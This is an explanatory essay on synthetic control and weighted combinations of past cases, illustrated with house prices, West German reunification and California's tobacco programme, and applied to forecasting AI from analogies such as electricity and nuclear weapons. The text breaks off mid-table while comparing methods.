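# Synthetic control and weighted mixes of past technologies as a forecast for AI

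## Why combine several past cases to predict a new one?

Synthetic control is a statistical method for studying one unusual case, such as a single country, city or state. An analyst compares that case with a weighted average of other cases, choosing the weights to make the two as similar as possible. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003, in a study of terrorism's economic effects in Spain. Economists now use it widely to judge policies after the fact, and Susan Athey and Guido Imbens, in *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), called it arguably the field's most important innovation in fifteen years. A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to predict something that has no close precedent, such as artificial intelligence, from a mix of things that each resemble it in part.

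Most forecasting advice is to start from a class of similar past cases, count how they turned out, and expect the new case to turn out about the same. This fails when the new case fits several classes whose outcomes differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it is a problem for the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability as well as the account that equates probability with frequency.

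Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell a standard example. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Ten of the thousand are boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout, the only one there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as an attendee, 10% if we treat him as a scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the counts give Alfred away: nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, only ten people paid, so the one man in both groups must have paid. The example needs the counts to be rough.)

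Narrowing the reference class helps only up to a point, because an insurer who looks for people identical to a customer in every respect will find none. Roth and Tolbert offer a remedy, but it requires many cases. A hospital that predicts readmission for thousands of patients can take the patients on whom two models disagree, see what happened to them, and correct whichever model was wrong. Nobody can do that for a case that occurs only once. Presidential elections pose a milder version of this problem. *Learning What is Similar* points out that past candidates are clearly relevant to a new one's chances, but no two are alike enough for simple counting.

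The psychologist Daniel Kahneman guessed that Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, whom he considered the expert, would advise picking more than one reference class, looking at the statistics for all of them, and thinking more if they disagree (remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting An Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman*, 2023). That seems right, but it leaves open how to do that further thinking, and one proposal is to weight the cases.

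### Three ways to price a house

*Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) opens with a small-scale version of this problem, in which a homeowner wants to know what her house will sell for. Other houses have sold, but none is exactly like hers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three nearby houses have sold recently.

| | Floor area (m²) | Garden (m²) | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
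| House A | 100 | 200 | 300,000 |
| House B | 120 | 600 | 400,000 |
| House C | 160 | 200 | 460,000 |
| Her house | 120 | 300 | ? |

Her house is the *target case*, the case whose outcome she wants to predict. Each of the three sold houses is a *donor*, a comparison case with a known outcome, and together they form the *donor pool*. Floor area and garden are the *attributes*, the measured features she uses to compare the houses.

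She could pick the closest case. House A is probably the closest overall, which suggests $300,000, but that is likely too low because A is smaller than her house in both respects. If she thinks buyers care only about floor area, the closest case is B and the estimate rises to $400,000.

She could also average the whole class, which gives about $387,000. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting, or taking the outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives an example that goes back to Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which a team estimates how long it will need to design a curriculum by looking at how long earlier teams took. The average uses all the evidence, but it ignores everything that distinguishes her house from the others.

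Or she could combine half of A, a quarter of B and a quarter of C into an imaginary house with exactly 120 m² of floor and 300 m² of garden. Those shares are the *donor weights*. Applying them to the prices gives a forecast of $150,000 + $100,000 + $115,000 = $365,000. A forecast that is a weighted average of the donors' outcomes is called a *blend*.

A looser kind of weighting is easy to confuse with this one. Gilboa and colleagues score each past case separately on its resemblance to the new case, multiply each outcome by its score, add the results, and divide by the sum of the scores. This gives the plain average if all the scores are equal, and uses only exact matches if only identical cases score above zero. Between these extremes, the forecaster accepts less similar cases in order to use more of them.

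Suppose the homeowner finds A twice as similar to her house as B or C. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 happen to give $365,000 again. If an identical house next door to A also sells for $300,000, the scores become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the forecast drops to about $343,000, although her house hasn't changed. The blend that has to match her house's attributes stays at $365,000, because A and its duplicate together get the half of the weight that A had alone. Near-duplicates are common among technologies (the telegraph and the telephone, say), so a forecaster who scores them one at a time can count the same precedent twice without noticing.

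The $365,000 estimate is exactly right if buyers pay one fixed sum per square metre of floor and another per square metre of garden. If gardens stop adding value beyond a certain size, or if a garden is worth more to the owner of a big house, the blend can match both attributes exactly and still give the wrong price. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, calls this error interpolation bias and warns that it can be large when the donors differ a lot from the target and the blend matches only because those differences cancel out.

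People price homes by rules, such as a fixed amount per square metre, as well as by comparison with similar homes. Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman (2004) compared the two methods in *Rule-Based and Case-Based Reasoning in Housing Prices* and found that similar cases were relatively better at explaining rents, and rules relatively better at explaining sale prices. Our homeowner would gain nothing by switching to a rule, because a straight line that passes through her three sales also gives $365,000.

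A real study allows the same comparison of the three approaches. Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2015) asked how rich West Germany would have been if it had not reunified with the East in 1990, using a donor pool of 16 other industrialized countries. Austria was the closest single country, but its trade openness was 74.6, against West Germany's 56.8. The plain average of the 16 countries was too low on income per head ($13,669 against $15,809) and on schooling (38.7 against 55.5). A mix of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands matched West Germany closely on all three measures, with income of $15,802, trade openness of 56.9 and schooling of 55.2. The match was worse on inflation, which was 3.5% in the mix and 2.6% in West Germany.

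### What a weighted average can reach

The miss on inflation has a geometrical cause. In standard synthetic control no donor weight is negative and the weights sum to one, so a blend can never land beyond the donors. The set of attribute values that some blend can reproduce is the donors' *convex hull*. In symbols, if $X_j$ lists the attributes of donor $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight, the hull contains every point

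$$\sum_j w_j X_j \quad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

With one attribute and two donors, the hull is the line segment between them. Athey and Imbens use the example of Miami, where the economist David Card studied the labour market after the Mariel boatlift of 1980 brought in many Cubans. If Miami's wages before the boatlift were between Atlanta's and Houston's, with Houston's the highest, a mix of Houston and Atlanta makes a better comparison than either city alone. With invented wages of $9 an hour in Atlanta, $10 in Miami and $12 in Houston, Miami lies a third of the way from Atlanta to Houston, so Houston gets a weight of one third and Atlanta two thirds. If Miami's wage had been $13, the closest available mix would have been Houston alone, which is still $1 too low.

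With two attributes and three donors, the hull is a triangle. The homeowner's house had an exact match because it lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. A house with 150 m² of floor and a 500 m² garden would lie outside the triangle, even though both numbers fall within the donors' ranges (100 to 160 m² for floors and 200 to 600 m² for gardens). This is because the only donor with a big garden has a modest floor.

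The forecaster then has to choose which attribute to match. If she matches the floor area, the best mix is a quarter B and three quarters C, which predicts $445,000 but leaves the garden 200 m² too small. If she matches the garden, the best mix is three quarters B and a quarter C, which predicts $415,000 but leaves the floor area 20 m² too small. The straight-line rule matches both attributes by giving house A a weight of minus one third, and it predicts about $468,000, more than any of the three houses sold for. The ban on negative weights exists to prevent this kind of extrapolation.

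The target usually lies outside the hull, the set of all weighted averages of the past cases. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, treat this as the case of primary interest in applications. They describe the method as a projection that finds the point in the hull nearest to the target, with distance depending on how much each attribute counts. The target is more likely to fall outside the hull as the analyst tries to match more attributes. A small gap may do little harm, as with West German inflation, but Abadie advises against using the method when the gap is large.

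A weighted average of past outcomes also cannot exceed the largest of them. Gilboa and colleagues imagine five past cases in which an attribute took the values 1 to 5 and the outcome equalled the attribute each time. Anyone would predict 6 for a new case with the value 6, but a weighted average of the past outcomes can be at most 5. They count this inability to pick up a trend as a major limitation of their own rule, and it applies to any blend with non-negative weights that sum to one. Such a blend therefore cannot predict that a new technology will have larger effects than all of its donors.

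Adding donors can widen the hull, but it can also make the forecast less reliable. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work by Abadie and Jaume Vives-i-Bastida that a larger donor pool is not always better. With many donors and a short record to match, some combination will fit the target's past by accident, and an accidental fit doesn't help predict what comes next.

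### Looking back and looking ahead

The West German study and the house sale use the same arithmetic for different tasks. West German incomes after reunification are on record, so the study estimates the *counterfactual*, the income West Germans would have had without reunification. The house sale involves no such event, and the homeowner wants to predict an outcome that doesn't exist yet. *Differentially Private Synthetic Control* (2023) states that the same weights can estimate the target's path without an event that occurred, or predict its future observations when there was no event.

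Estimating what would have happened without an event differs from forecasting because the analyst can use data from after the event. *Wildfire and house prices* (2025) estimates what homes in Altadena, California, would have cost without the fire of January 2025. It first weights other cities so that their combined prices track Altadena's before the fire, with recent periods counting for more. It then applies those weights to the other cities' prices after the fire. If mortgage rates rose that summer, the estimate reflects their effect on prices in those cities. Someone forecasting next year's prices can't apply the weights this way, because next year's prices are unknown for the other cities too.

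One way round this is to choose donors whose histories are already complete and line them up by *event time*, the time since a starting event in each case, rather than by calendar date. Basketball analysts do this with careers. In *Comparable Careers By Quality and Shape, Part II*, Paine (2010) looked for similar players by comparing their contributions to team wins season by season, first by the number of seasons played and then by age. A veteran's tenth season can then inform a guess about a young player's tenth, years before it happens. But the two careers don't share a calendar, so the veteran played under other rules and against other opponents, and his record contains none of the shocks that will affect the young player.

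On the other hand, a forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome. Nobody will ever observe Altadena without the fire, so the estimate of prices there without it can only be judged by how well the weighted mix tracked prices before the fire and by similar checks.

A forecast for AI based on past cases depends largely on which cases are chosen. Writers compare AI with electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet. Electricity is a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The comparison suggests effects that build up over decades as businesses reorganize. Nuclear weapons suggest control by a handful of states, with secrecy and treaties. The internet suggests fast spread through private firms, with regulation following later. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (someone with an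 exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), estimates that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least another dozen reference classes, and recommends consulting many of them. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, suggests averaging three to five cases, which may come from different classes. Its example uses language models, nuclear technology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and concludes that dangerous capabilities often emerge within two to five years of a breakthrough, though it gives no duration for any of the three and doesn't weight them. A composite analogue, a weighted combination of several past technologies, is meant to use electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet together, in whatever proportions make the mixture look most like AI.

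## How does synthetic control choose its weights?

The homeowner with three comparison houses could work out her weights by hand, because only one mix of the three matched her floor area and garden exactly. Most studies have more attributes, more donors and no exact match, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the closest mix.

The method's inventors first needed a rule for choosing weights when they studied the Basque Country, where political terrorism broke out in the late 1960s. The region was richer and more industrial than most of Spain, so the rest of the country was a poor comparison. In *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) compared it with a weighted mix of other regions and found that Basque GDP per head fell by about 10 percentage points relative to the mix. A tutorial, *Synthetic Control in R*, reanalyzes the data and gives Catalonia a weight of 85%,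 Madrid 15% and every other region zero. Before 1970, that mix had a GDP per head of about $5,270, compared with $5,280 in the Basque Country and $3,580 in the average donor region.

In 2010 Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller applied the method to California's 1988 tobacco control programme and released free software that did a lot to spread it. McClelland and Gault (2017) go through that study step by step in *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy*. Abadie and colleagues matched California to a mix of other states on income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, the price of cigarettes, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. They estimated that by 2000 the programme had cut yearly cigarette sales by 26 packs per person.

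### From attributes to weights

Number the target case 1 and the donors 2 to $J+1$. Let $X_1$ be the list of the target's attributes and $X_0$ the table of the donors' attributes, with one column per donor. A set of donor weights $W$ produces a mix with attributes $X_0W$. The analyst looks for the weights that make the gap between $X_1$ and $X_0W$ as small as possible, provided that no weight is negative and they sum to one. With $k$ attributes, the size of the gap is

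$$\|X_1 - X_0W\| = \sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{k} v_h \left(X_{h1} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj}\right)^2}.$$

For each attribute $h$, the bracket contains the difference between the target and the mix. The number $v_h$ is the importance of that attribute, and $V$ is the full list of these importances. Once the analyst has fixed $V$, a computer can easily find the donor weights.

Choosing $V$ is harder, and the choice affects the forecast whenever the match is inexact. For the house with the big floor and the big garden, which no mix of A, B and C could reproduce, the forecast was $445,000 if only floor area counted and $415,000 if only the garden did. If both importances are set to one, the garden dominates, because garden sizes differ by hundreds of square metres and floor areas by tens, and the forecast is again about $415,000. The simplest rule in use sets each importance to one divided by the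 attribute's variance, which puts the two attributes on the same scale and gives a forecast of about $426,000.

That rule ignores how well each attribute predicts the outcome. The usual alternative is to try many versions of $V$, compute the donor weights for each, and keep the version whose mix comes closest to the target's past outcomes. In the Basque case, this means picking the importances that make the mix best match Basque GDP before the terrorism.

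A $V$ that fits the past well may still predict badly, so in their 2015 study of West Germany Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller split the past in two. Abadie describes the procedure:

1. Divide the years before the event into a training period and a later validation period.
2. For each candidate $V$, compute donor weights from the attributes in the training period.
3. Measure how far each resulting mix misses the target's outcomes in the validation period, and keep the $V$ with the smallest misses.
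4. With that $V$, compute the final donor weights from the most recent attributes.

This procedure doesn't always give a single answer. In *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, Klößner and colleagues could not reproduce the German results when they switched software packages or changed the order of the variables, because several versions of $V$ did equally well in step 3. The differences were negligible for the main German estimate but substantial for several robustness checks. Abadie advises showing that the conclusions don't depend much on $V$.

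### West Germany before reunification

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, matched West Germany on six attributes, averaged over all or part of the 1980s. Here are the full figures for the five-country mix (42% Austria), Austria alone and the plain average.

| | West Germany | Weighted mix | Austria alone | Plain average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
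| GDP per head ($) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 13,669 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 59.8 |
| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.8 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.9 |

The mix is at least as close to West Germany as Austria or the plain average is on every row, including inflation, the only row where the mix is visibly off.

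Many economists would have used linear regression here. They would fit a line relating the 16 countries' attributes to their later incomes, then use it to predict West Germany's income from its attributes. Like the straight-line rule for house prices, this prediction is a weighted sum in which some weights can be negative. Austria gets 0.26, Japan 0.19, the Netherlands 0.14 and the United States 0.13, while Greece gets −0.09, Portugal −0.08, Italy −0.05 and Spain −0.01. A boom in Greece would therefore lower West Germany's predicted income, which is hard to defend.

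The regression weights match all six attributes exactly, including inflation. But they would do that even if the donors were nothing like West Germany, so the exact match isn't evidence that the comparison is good. With non-negative weights, the analyst can still see where the weighted donors differ from West Germany.

Restricting the weights also changes the estimate. Another tutorial, *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, matches West Germany on its income history alone. With non-negative weights that sum to one, reunification lowered West German income in 2003 by an estimated $3,465 a head. With unrestricted regression weights, the estimated loss is $2,380, nearly a third less, and the fit to incomes before 1990 is closer.

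Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, noticed that the incomes the study reported in 2002 dollars were actually in current dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Erratum*, accepted the correction but said it changes only the interpretation of the results, not their validity. In their *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*, they converted the incomes to 1990 dollars before choosing the weights, and the five-country mix barely changed (Japan's weight went from 0.16 to 0.15).

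Francis's other, more serious complaint about the data is that comparisons of real income between countries depend on which reference year's prices are used. He repeated the study with every reference year from 1960 to 2003, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a statistically significant effect at the 10% level. The adjustment in the appendix doesn't fix this, because dividing every country's income by the same American price index leaves the ratios between countries in any given year unchanged.

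### Why most donors get no weight

Eleven of the 16 countries get zero weight in the German mix, for a geometrical reason. With two attributes, the convex hull is a polygon with the outermost donors at its corners. If the target lies outside the polygon, the closest point to it is on an edge or at a corner. A point on an edge is a mix of the two donors at its ends, so every other donor gets zero weight. House A got no weight in the match for the house with the big floor and the big garden for the same reason.

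With three attributes, the polygon becomes a solid with flat triangular faces, and the point closest to the target is a mix of at most three donors. In general, when the target is outside the hull, the number of donors that get weight is at most the number of attributes, barring coincidences such as three donors lying on one line. In the German study, which had six attributes, five donors got weight.

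A target inside the hull raises a different problem, because many mixes may match it perfectly. Suppose our homeowner matches the 120 m² house on floor area alone. House B fits exactly and predicts a price of $400,000. A mix of two thirds A and one third C also fits exactly, but predicts about $353,000. Any weighted average of these two fits as well, so there are infinitely many solutions in between. A computer will return one of them, possibly one that relies on donors very unlike the target. Abadie suggests limiting the donor pool to the cases closest to the target, and some modified estimators penalize distant donors.

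An analyst can also limit the number of donors. The best four-country mix, which leaves out the Netherlands, still has an income of $15,801, but its schooling figure rises to 57.6. The best two-country mix, 76% Austria and 24% United States, is only $228 short on income but misses trade openness by almost five points. These smaller mixes are less stable. When Abadie and colleagues first converted incomes to 1990 dollars, the two-country mix changed to 53% Austria and 47% United States.

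### Why a long match counts as evidence

Matching six attributes would prove little if West German incomes also depended on things that nobody had measured. In 2010 Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller addressed this with a *factor model*, in which each case's outcome is a sum of common trends, each multiplied by that case's own sensitivity to it. Without the event under study, the outcome of case $j$ at time $t$ is

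$$Y_{jt} = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a trend that moves every case equally, such as worldwide growth. $Z_j$ stands for the attributes of case $j$ that the analyst has measured, and $\theta_t$ for how much they matter at time $t$. $\lambda_t$ stands for other trends, and $\mu_j$ for the case's unmeasured sensitivities to them. If one of those trends is the price of oil, one of the numbers in $\mu_j$ is how strongly the oil price affects country $j$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{jt}$, is noise that affects one case in one period.

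Subtracting the mix from the target gives the error of the mix:

$$Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt} = \theta_t\Big(Z_1 - \sum_j w_j Z_j\Big) + \lambda_t\Big(\mu_1 - \sum_j w_j \mu_j\Big) + \Big(\varepsilon_{1t} - \sum_j w_j \varepsilon_{jt}\Big).$$

The common trend $\delta_t$ cancels because the weights sum to one. Matching the measured attributes removes the first term on the right. If the mix also matches the target's unmeasured sensitivities, the second term disappears too, leaving only noise.

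Nobody can match $\mu_1$ directly, but past outcomes contain information about it. Suppose oil is expensive in one decade and cheap in the next. A mix that depends on oil much more than West Germany does would fall behind in the first decade and catch up in the second. It could track West Germany through both decades only if noise happened to cancel the difference year after year, which is unlikely if the period is long or the noise is small.

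The 2010 paper uses this to bound the bias, the average error that remains. The bound shrinks as the number of periods before the event grows relative to the size of the noise, but more donors or more unmeasured factors make it larger.

*Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a short history allows an accidental match. The target's outcome is 1 plus noise, every donor's outcome is 0 plus noise, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst sees only one period before the event. With enough donors, a few will be at 1 or above by luck, and she can build a mix that matches the target exactly. That luck doesn't carry over to the next period, so the mix falls back to around 0 while the target stays around 1, and she mistakes the difference for an effect of the event.

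Suppose the target's outcome is 1 and the noise follows a bell curve, independently for each donor and period. A match requires at least one donor to reach 1. With 16 donors and one period, the chance of that is about 94%, or 31% if the noise is half as large. With the original noise and ten periods, the chance that any donor averages at least 1 is about 1%. But if the analyst then enlarges the donor pool to 1,000, that chance rises to 54%.

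The German mix does well by this standard. It followed West German income closely from 1960 to 1990, although the only income figure among the six attributes was the average for 1981–90. A new technology with three or four years of data on its spread is much more like the example from Pickett and colleagues, especially if the analyst searches a long list of older technologies for a match.

This argument has three limits. The bound assumes that the mix matches the target, so a long history doesn't help if the fit is poor. It also assumes that each case's sensitivities stay the same, which is less plausible the further back the data go. Abadie suggests giving recent years more importance for this reason. Finally, the factor model is linear, so if the true relationship isn't, the estimate can have interpolation bias even when the match is close.

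### When the method applies

The donors must not have gone through an event like the one under study. For California, this meant excluding four states that had started their own tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents a pack, and the District of Columbia. That left 38 states. Other events can also affect the target. McClelland and Gault point out that California added a further 50-cent tax in 1999, so the estimates for 1999 and 2000 combine the effects of two policies.

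Abadie also recommends dropping any donor that suffered a large shock of its own, if that shock would not have hit the target. Analysts have to judge which donors to drop, and they often do so after seeing how the donors turned out. Francis objects that the German study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which may have made reunification look more costly than it was. As a safeguard, an analyst can choose the donors and publish the weights before anyone knows the outcomes, because the weights depend only on data from before the event.

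Synthetic control requires that people not react to the event before its official date. If smokers stockpile cigarettes ahead of a tax, sales rise just before it and fall just after. Researchers can fix this by moving the starting date back to before the stockpiling. This does little harm, because the method estimates the effect separately for each year, so an early year with no effect will show none.

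The event must not affect the donors either. If Californians drive to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes, Nevada's sales go up and it stops being a fair comparison. This requirement conflicts with the need for similar donors, because neighbours tend to resemble the target economically but are also the most exposed to what happens there. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands make up 62% of the German mix. If reunification lowered their incomes by drawing away trade and investment, the study underestimates the cost to West Germany. An analyst can reason like this only because so few countries have any weight.

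Finally, the target has to be close to the hull. If its outcome is already higher than that of every donor, the analyst can match on growth rates or year-to-year changes instead of levels. This can help when the target is a technology that is bigger or spreading faster than its predecessors. But it only works if the level doesn't influence later changes, and in economics it may, since some theories predict that poor countries grow faster than rich ones. Year-to-year changes are also noisier than levels, which makes false matches more likely.

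### How much the settings matter

The 2010 proofs hold for any choice of $V$, and some researchers have concluded that the choice is unimportant. The two most popular software packages, written for the statistics programs R and Stata, choose $V$ differently by default. The R package searches for the $V$ that gives the best fit to past outcomes. The Stata package uses a shortcut, regressing past outcomes on the attributes and making each attribute's importance proportional to its squared coefficient.

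Pickett and colleagues tested these and other choices on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They based the data on Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its mineral wealth since 1982. They used surveys from 1977 to 1986 to get the share of people in each state who worked part-time, along with the state's wages and its make-up by race, education and industry. They fitted models to these figures to generate 100 periods of data for every state, then added an effect of 1.7 percentage points to Alaska's part-time share in the second half of those periods.

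The simulations varied how much Alaska's attributes differed from those of other states (four versions) and whether outcomes followed a factor model or an ordinary linear one, giving eight scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. The set-up was favorable to synthetic control because attributes affected outcomes in the same linear way in every state.

The choice of $V$ made no clear difference in three of the eight scenarios, including both in which Alaska resembled the other states. In the other five, which include the two closest to the real differences between states, the Stata shortcut gave the largest errors. The paper recommends never using the shortcut and favors a modified estimator that allows some extrapolation.

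When attributes are shares that add up to 100%, such as education levels, analysts usually leave one category out because the others imply it. The choice of which category to omit is even more arbitrary, but it affects the importances. It has no effect on a regression's predictions, but it changes the coefficients, which the Stata shortcut squares to get the importances. In one example from the paper, an unrelated attribute gets 28%, 46% or 25% of the total importance depending on which of three categories the analyst omits. Omitting a category also causes a second problem when the match is inexact, because a close match on the included categories no longer guarantees a close match on the omitted one.

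Pickett and colleagues ran all 60 ways of leaving out one of three race categories, one of four education categories and one of five industry categories. The estimates varied by a little over 5% of the outcome's standard deviation when the states were alike. In the worst scenario, they varied by 35% with the R default and 55% with the Stata shortcut. Someone who sorts technologies into types, such as military, industrial and consumer, would face the same arbitrary choice of which type to leave out. The simplest remedy is to include every category.

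Some researchers drop attributes and match only on past outcomes. The factor model partly supports this, since a mix that reproduces a long enough history must have roughly the right attributes. Others do the same thing unintentionally by entering every past outcome as an attribute. McClelland and Gault cite a proof that the remaining attributes then have no influence on the weights.

In the simulations, standard synthetic control was safer with the other attributes included. Including them improved the fit to past outcomes 64% of the time and substantially reduced bias in those cases. In the other 36%, leaving them out improved the fit but reduced bias only slightly.

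How well a mix fit the past was a weak guide to its accuracy. In one of the more realistic scenarios, the rank correlation between misfit and bias was 0.45 for standard synthetic control with all attributes and 0.04 for a related method based on regression. Pickett and colleagues also imagined a researcher who tries nine versions of these methods and keeps the one that fits the past best. That version most often had the lowest bias of the nine, but having the highest bias was its third most common result. The version with the second-best fit had the lowest bias more often than the best-fitting one did. For standard synthetic control, the link between good fit and low bias weakened further when they shortened the history from 50 periods to 20 and then to 5.

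## What do the penalized, augmented and difference-in-differences versions repair?

The weaknesses of standard synthetic control come from the criteria it uses to choose weights, so computing the weights more accurately doesn't fix them. Abadie and Shang computed California's weights exactly, where the usual software searches for them numerically, and found almost the same effect of the tobacco programme as the 2010 study. A mix can match the target only because very different donors offset each other, fail to match it at all, or match it by accident. Statisticians have a modified version of the method for each of these problems, and each version has a drawback.

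### Penalizing distant donors

When the homeowner matched on floor area alone, standard synthetic control couldn't choose between house B and a mix of two thirds A and one third C. Abadie and L'Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, add a charge for each donor that is far from the target. The weights still can't be negative and still sum to one, but they now minimize

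$$\Big\|X_1-\sum_j w_jX_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j\,\|X_1-X_j\|^2 .$$

The first term is the mismatch between the target and the mix as a whole. The second is the average of each donor's squared distance from the target, weighted by the donor weights. Squared distances are never negative, so a donor that is too small can't cancel out one that is too big. A is 20 m² too small and C is 40 m² too big, so the second term for their mix is ⅔ × 400 + ⅓ × 1,600 = 800. For B it is zero, so any positive λ selects B.

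The textbook section *32.6 Estimation* describes the two extremes. With λ close to zero the result is standard synthetic control (plus a way of breaking ties), and with a very large λ it is nearest-neighbour matching, which uses only the closest donor. If the homeowner matches on both floor area and garden, dividing each squared difference by the attribute's variance, she gets:

| λ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Floor area of mix (m²) | Garden of mix (m²) | Forecast ($) |
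|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 120 | 300 | 365,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20% | 18% | 115 | 279 | 349,000 |
| 1 | 74% | 14% | 12% | 110 | 257 | 333,000 |
| 2.2 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 200 | 300,000 |

The penalty makes the match worse. If buyers pay fixed sums per square metre, the right answer is $365,000, and setting λ to 1 makes the forecast $32,000 too low. If prices don't rise in a straight line with area (because big gardens add little, say), relying on the closest house may do better. The best λ depends on how far prices depart from that line, which nobody knows in advance. Abadie and L'Hour designed the method for data on many separate treated cases, such as individual people or firms, so its users have plenty of cases for testing values of λ.

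The penalty doesn't help when the target is outside the convex hull. For the house with 150 m² of floor and a 500 m² garden, raising λ moves the forecast from $426,000 towards house B's $400,000, since B is the closest single donor, and worsens the match.

### Correcting the remaining mismatch

For that house, the best mix is 57% B and 43% C, which is about 13 m² short on floor area and 73 m² short on garden. Abadie's advice when the gap is large is not to use the method. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, suggest estimating how much the gap matters and adding that to the forecast:

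$$\hat Y_1=\sum_j w_jY_j+\Big[m(X_1)-\sum_j w_j\,m(X_j)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is any model that predicts outcomes from attributes. The bracketed term is the model's prediction for the target minus the weighted average of its predictions for the donors. If the mix matches the target well, this term is close to zero and the forecast barely changes.

A linear fit to the homeowner's three sales gives a price of $10,000 plus $2,667 per square metre of floor area and $117 per square metre of garden. At those rates, the missing floor area is worth about $34,000 and the missing garden about $8,500. Adding both to $426,000 gives $468,000, above every donor's price.

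A gets a negative weight because the model estimates the price of extra floor largely by comparing C with A, which has the same garden and 60 m² less floor. Adding the value of extra floor to the forecast therefore means adding some of C and subtracting some of A. After the correction, the weights are 75% on B, 58% on C and −33% on A, the same as in the straight-line rule.

The correction reproduces the straight-line rule exactly here because the line passes through all three sales. Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly recommend ridge regression, which shrinks the model's rates towards zero. If this halved both rates, the correction would fall to about $21,000, the forecast to $447,000, and the weight on A to −17%. They prove that the ridge version is equivalent to choosing weights that may be negative, with a penalty for moving away from the standard weights, so a single setting controls how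 far the forecast can extrapolate.

When the attributes are past outcomes, the model regresses later outcomes on earlier ones, so a miss in a year that predicts later outcomes well leads to a larger correction than the same miss in a year that predicts them poorly.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to Kansas, which cut taxes sharply in 2012, and found that the cut substantially reduced economic output. Mendez (2026) reruns the analysis in a tutorial, *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, and estimates that the cut lowered GDP per head by 3.9%. The correction accounts for about 1.1 points of that, even though the analysis used 49 states and data going back to 1990.

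The drawback is that the correction relies on the model exactly where there are no donors to check it. If extra floor space adds less value in very big houses, $468,000 is too high, and we couldn't tell from the three sales. But a forecaster who expects a technology to outgrow all its predecessors needs an estimate that can exceed the largest donor, and neither the standard method nor the penalized one can produce it.

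### Allowing a constant gap

Difference-in-differences, which is much older than synthetic control, compares the change in the target with the average change in the other cases. The cases can be at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have moved in parallel without the event. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2021) combine the two methods in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*. They choose donor weights that make the mix run parallel to the target before the event, at any distance, and assume that the distance would have stayed the same without it.

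With $T$ years before the event, the donor weights minimize

$$\sum_{t}\Big(w_0+\sum_j w_jY_{jt}-Y_{1t}\Big)^2+\zeta^2\,T\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The intercept $w_0$ allows for a constant gap between the mix and the target. The second term penalizes putting too much weight on a few donors, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They also weight the years. If $\bar Y_j$ is donor $j$'s average outcome after the event, the time weights $q_t$ minimize

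$$\sum_j\Big(q_0+\sum_{t} q_tY_{jt}-\bar Y_j\Big)^2 .$$

In other words, they favor the past years that best predict the donors' later outcomes, again apart from a constant gap $q_0$. The time weights can't be negative and sum to one, like the donor weights. The estimate of the target's average outcome without the event is then

$$\hat Y_1=\sum_j w_j\bar Y_j+\sum_t q_t\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big).$$

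Suppose a mix of states sold 120 packs of cigarettes per person in the years that count and 100 packs later, while the target sold 110 in the years that count. The target sold 10 fewer packs than the mix, so the estimate for its later sales is 100 − 10 = 90. This gap adjusts the estimate as the bracket does in the augmented formula, and Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this estimator is a special case of theirs.

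Arkhangelsky and colleagues compared five methods on California's tobacco programme, using 38 donor states, 19 years before the programme and 12 years after it.

| Method | Estimated effect (packs per person per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.3 | 17.7 |
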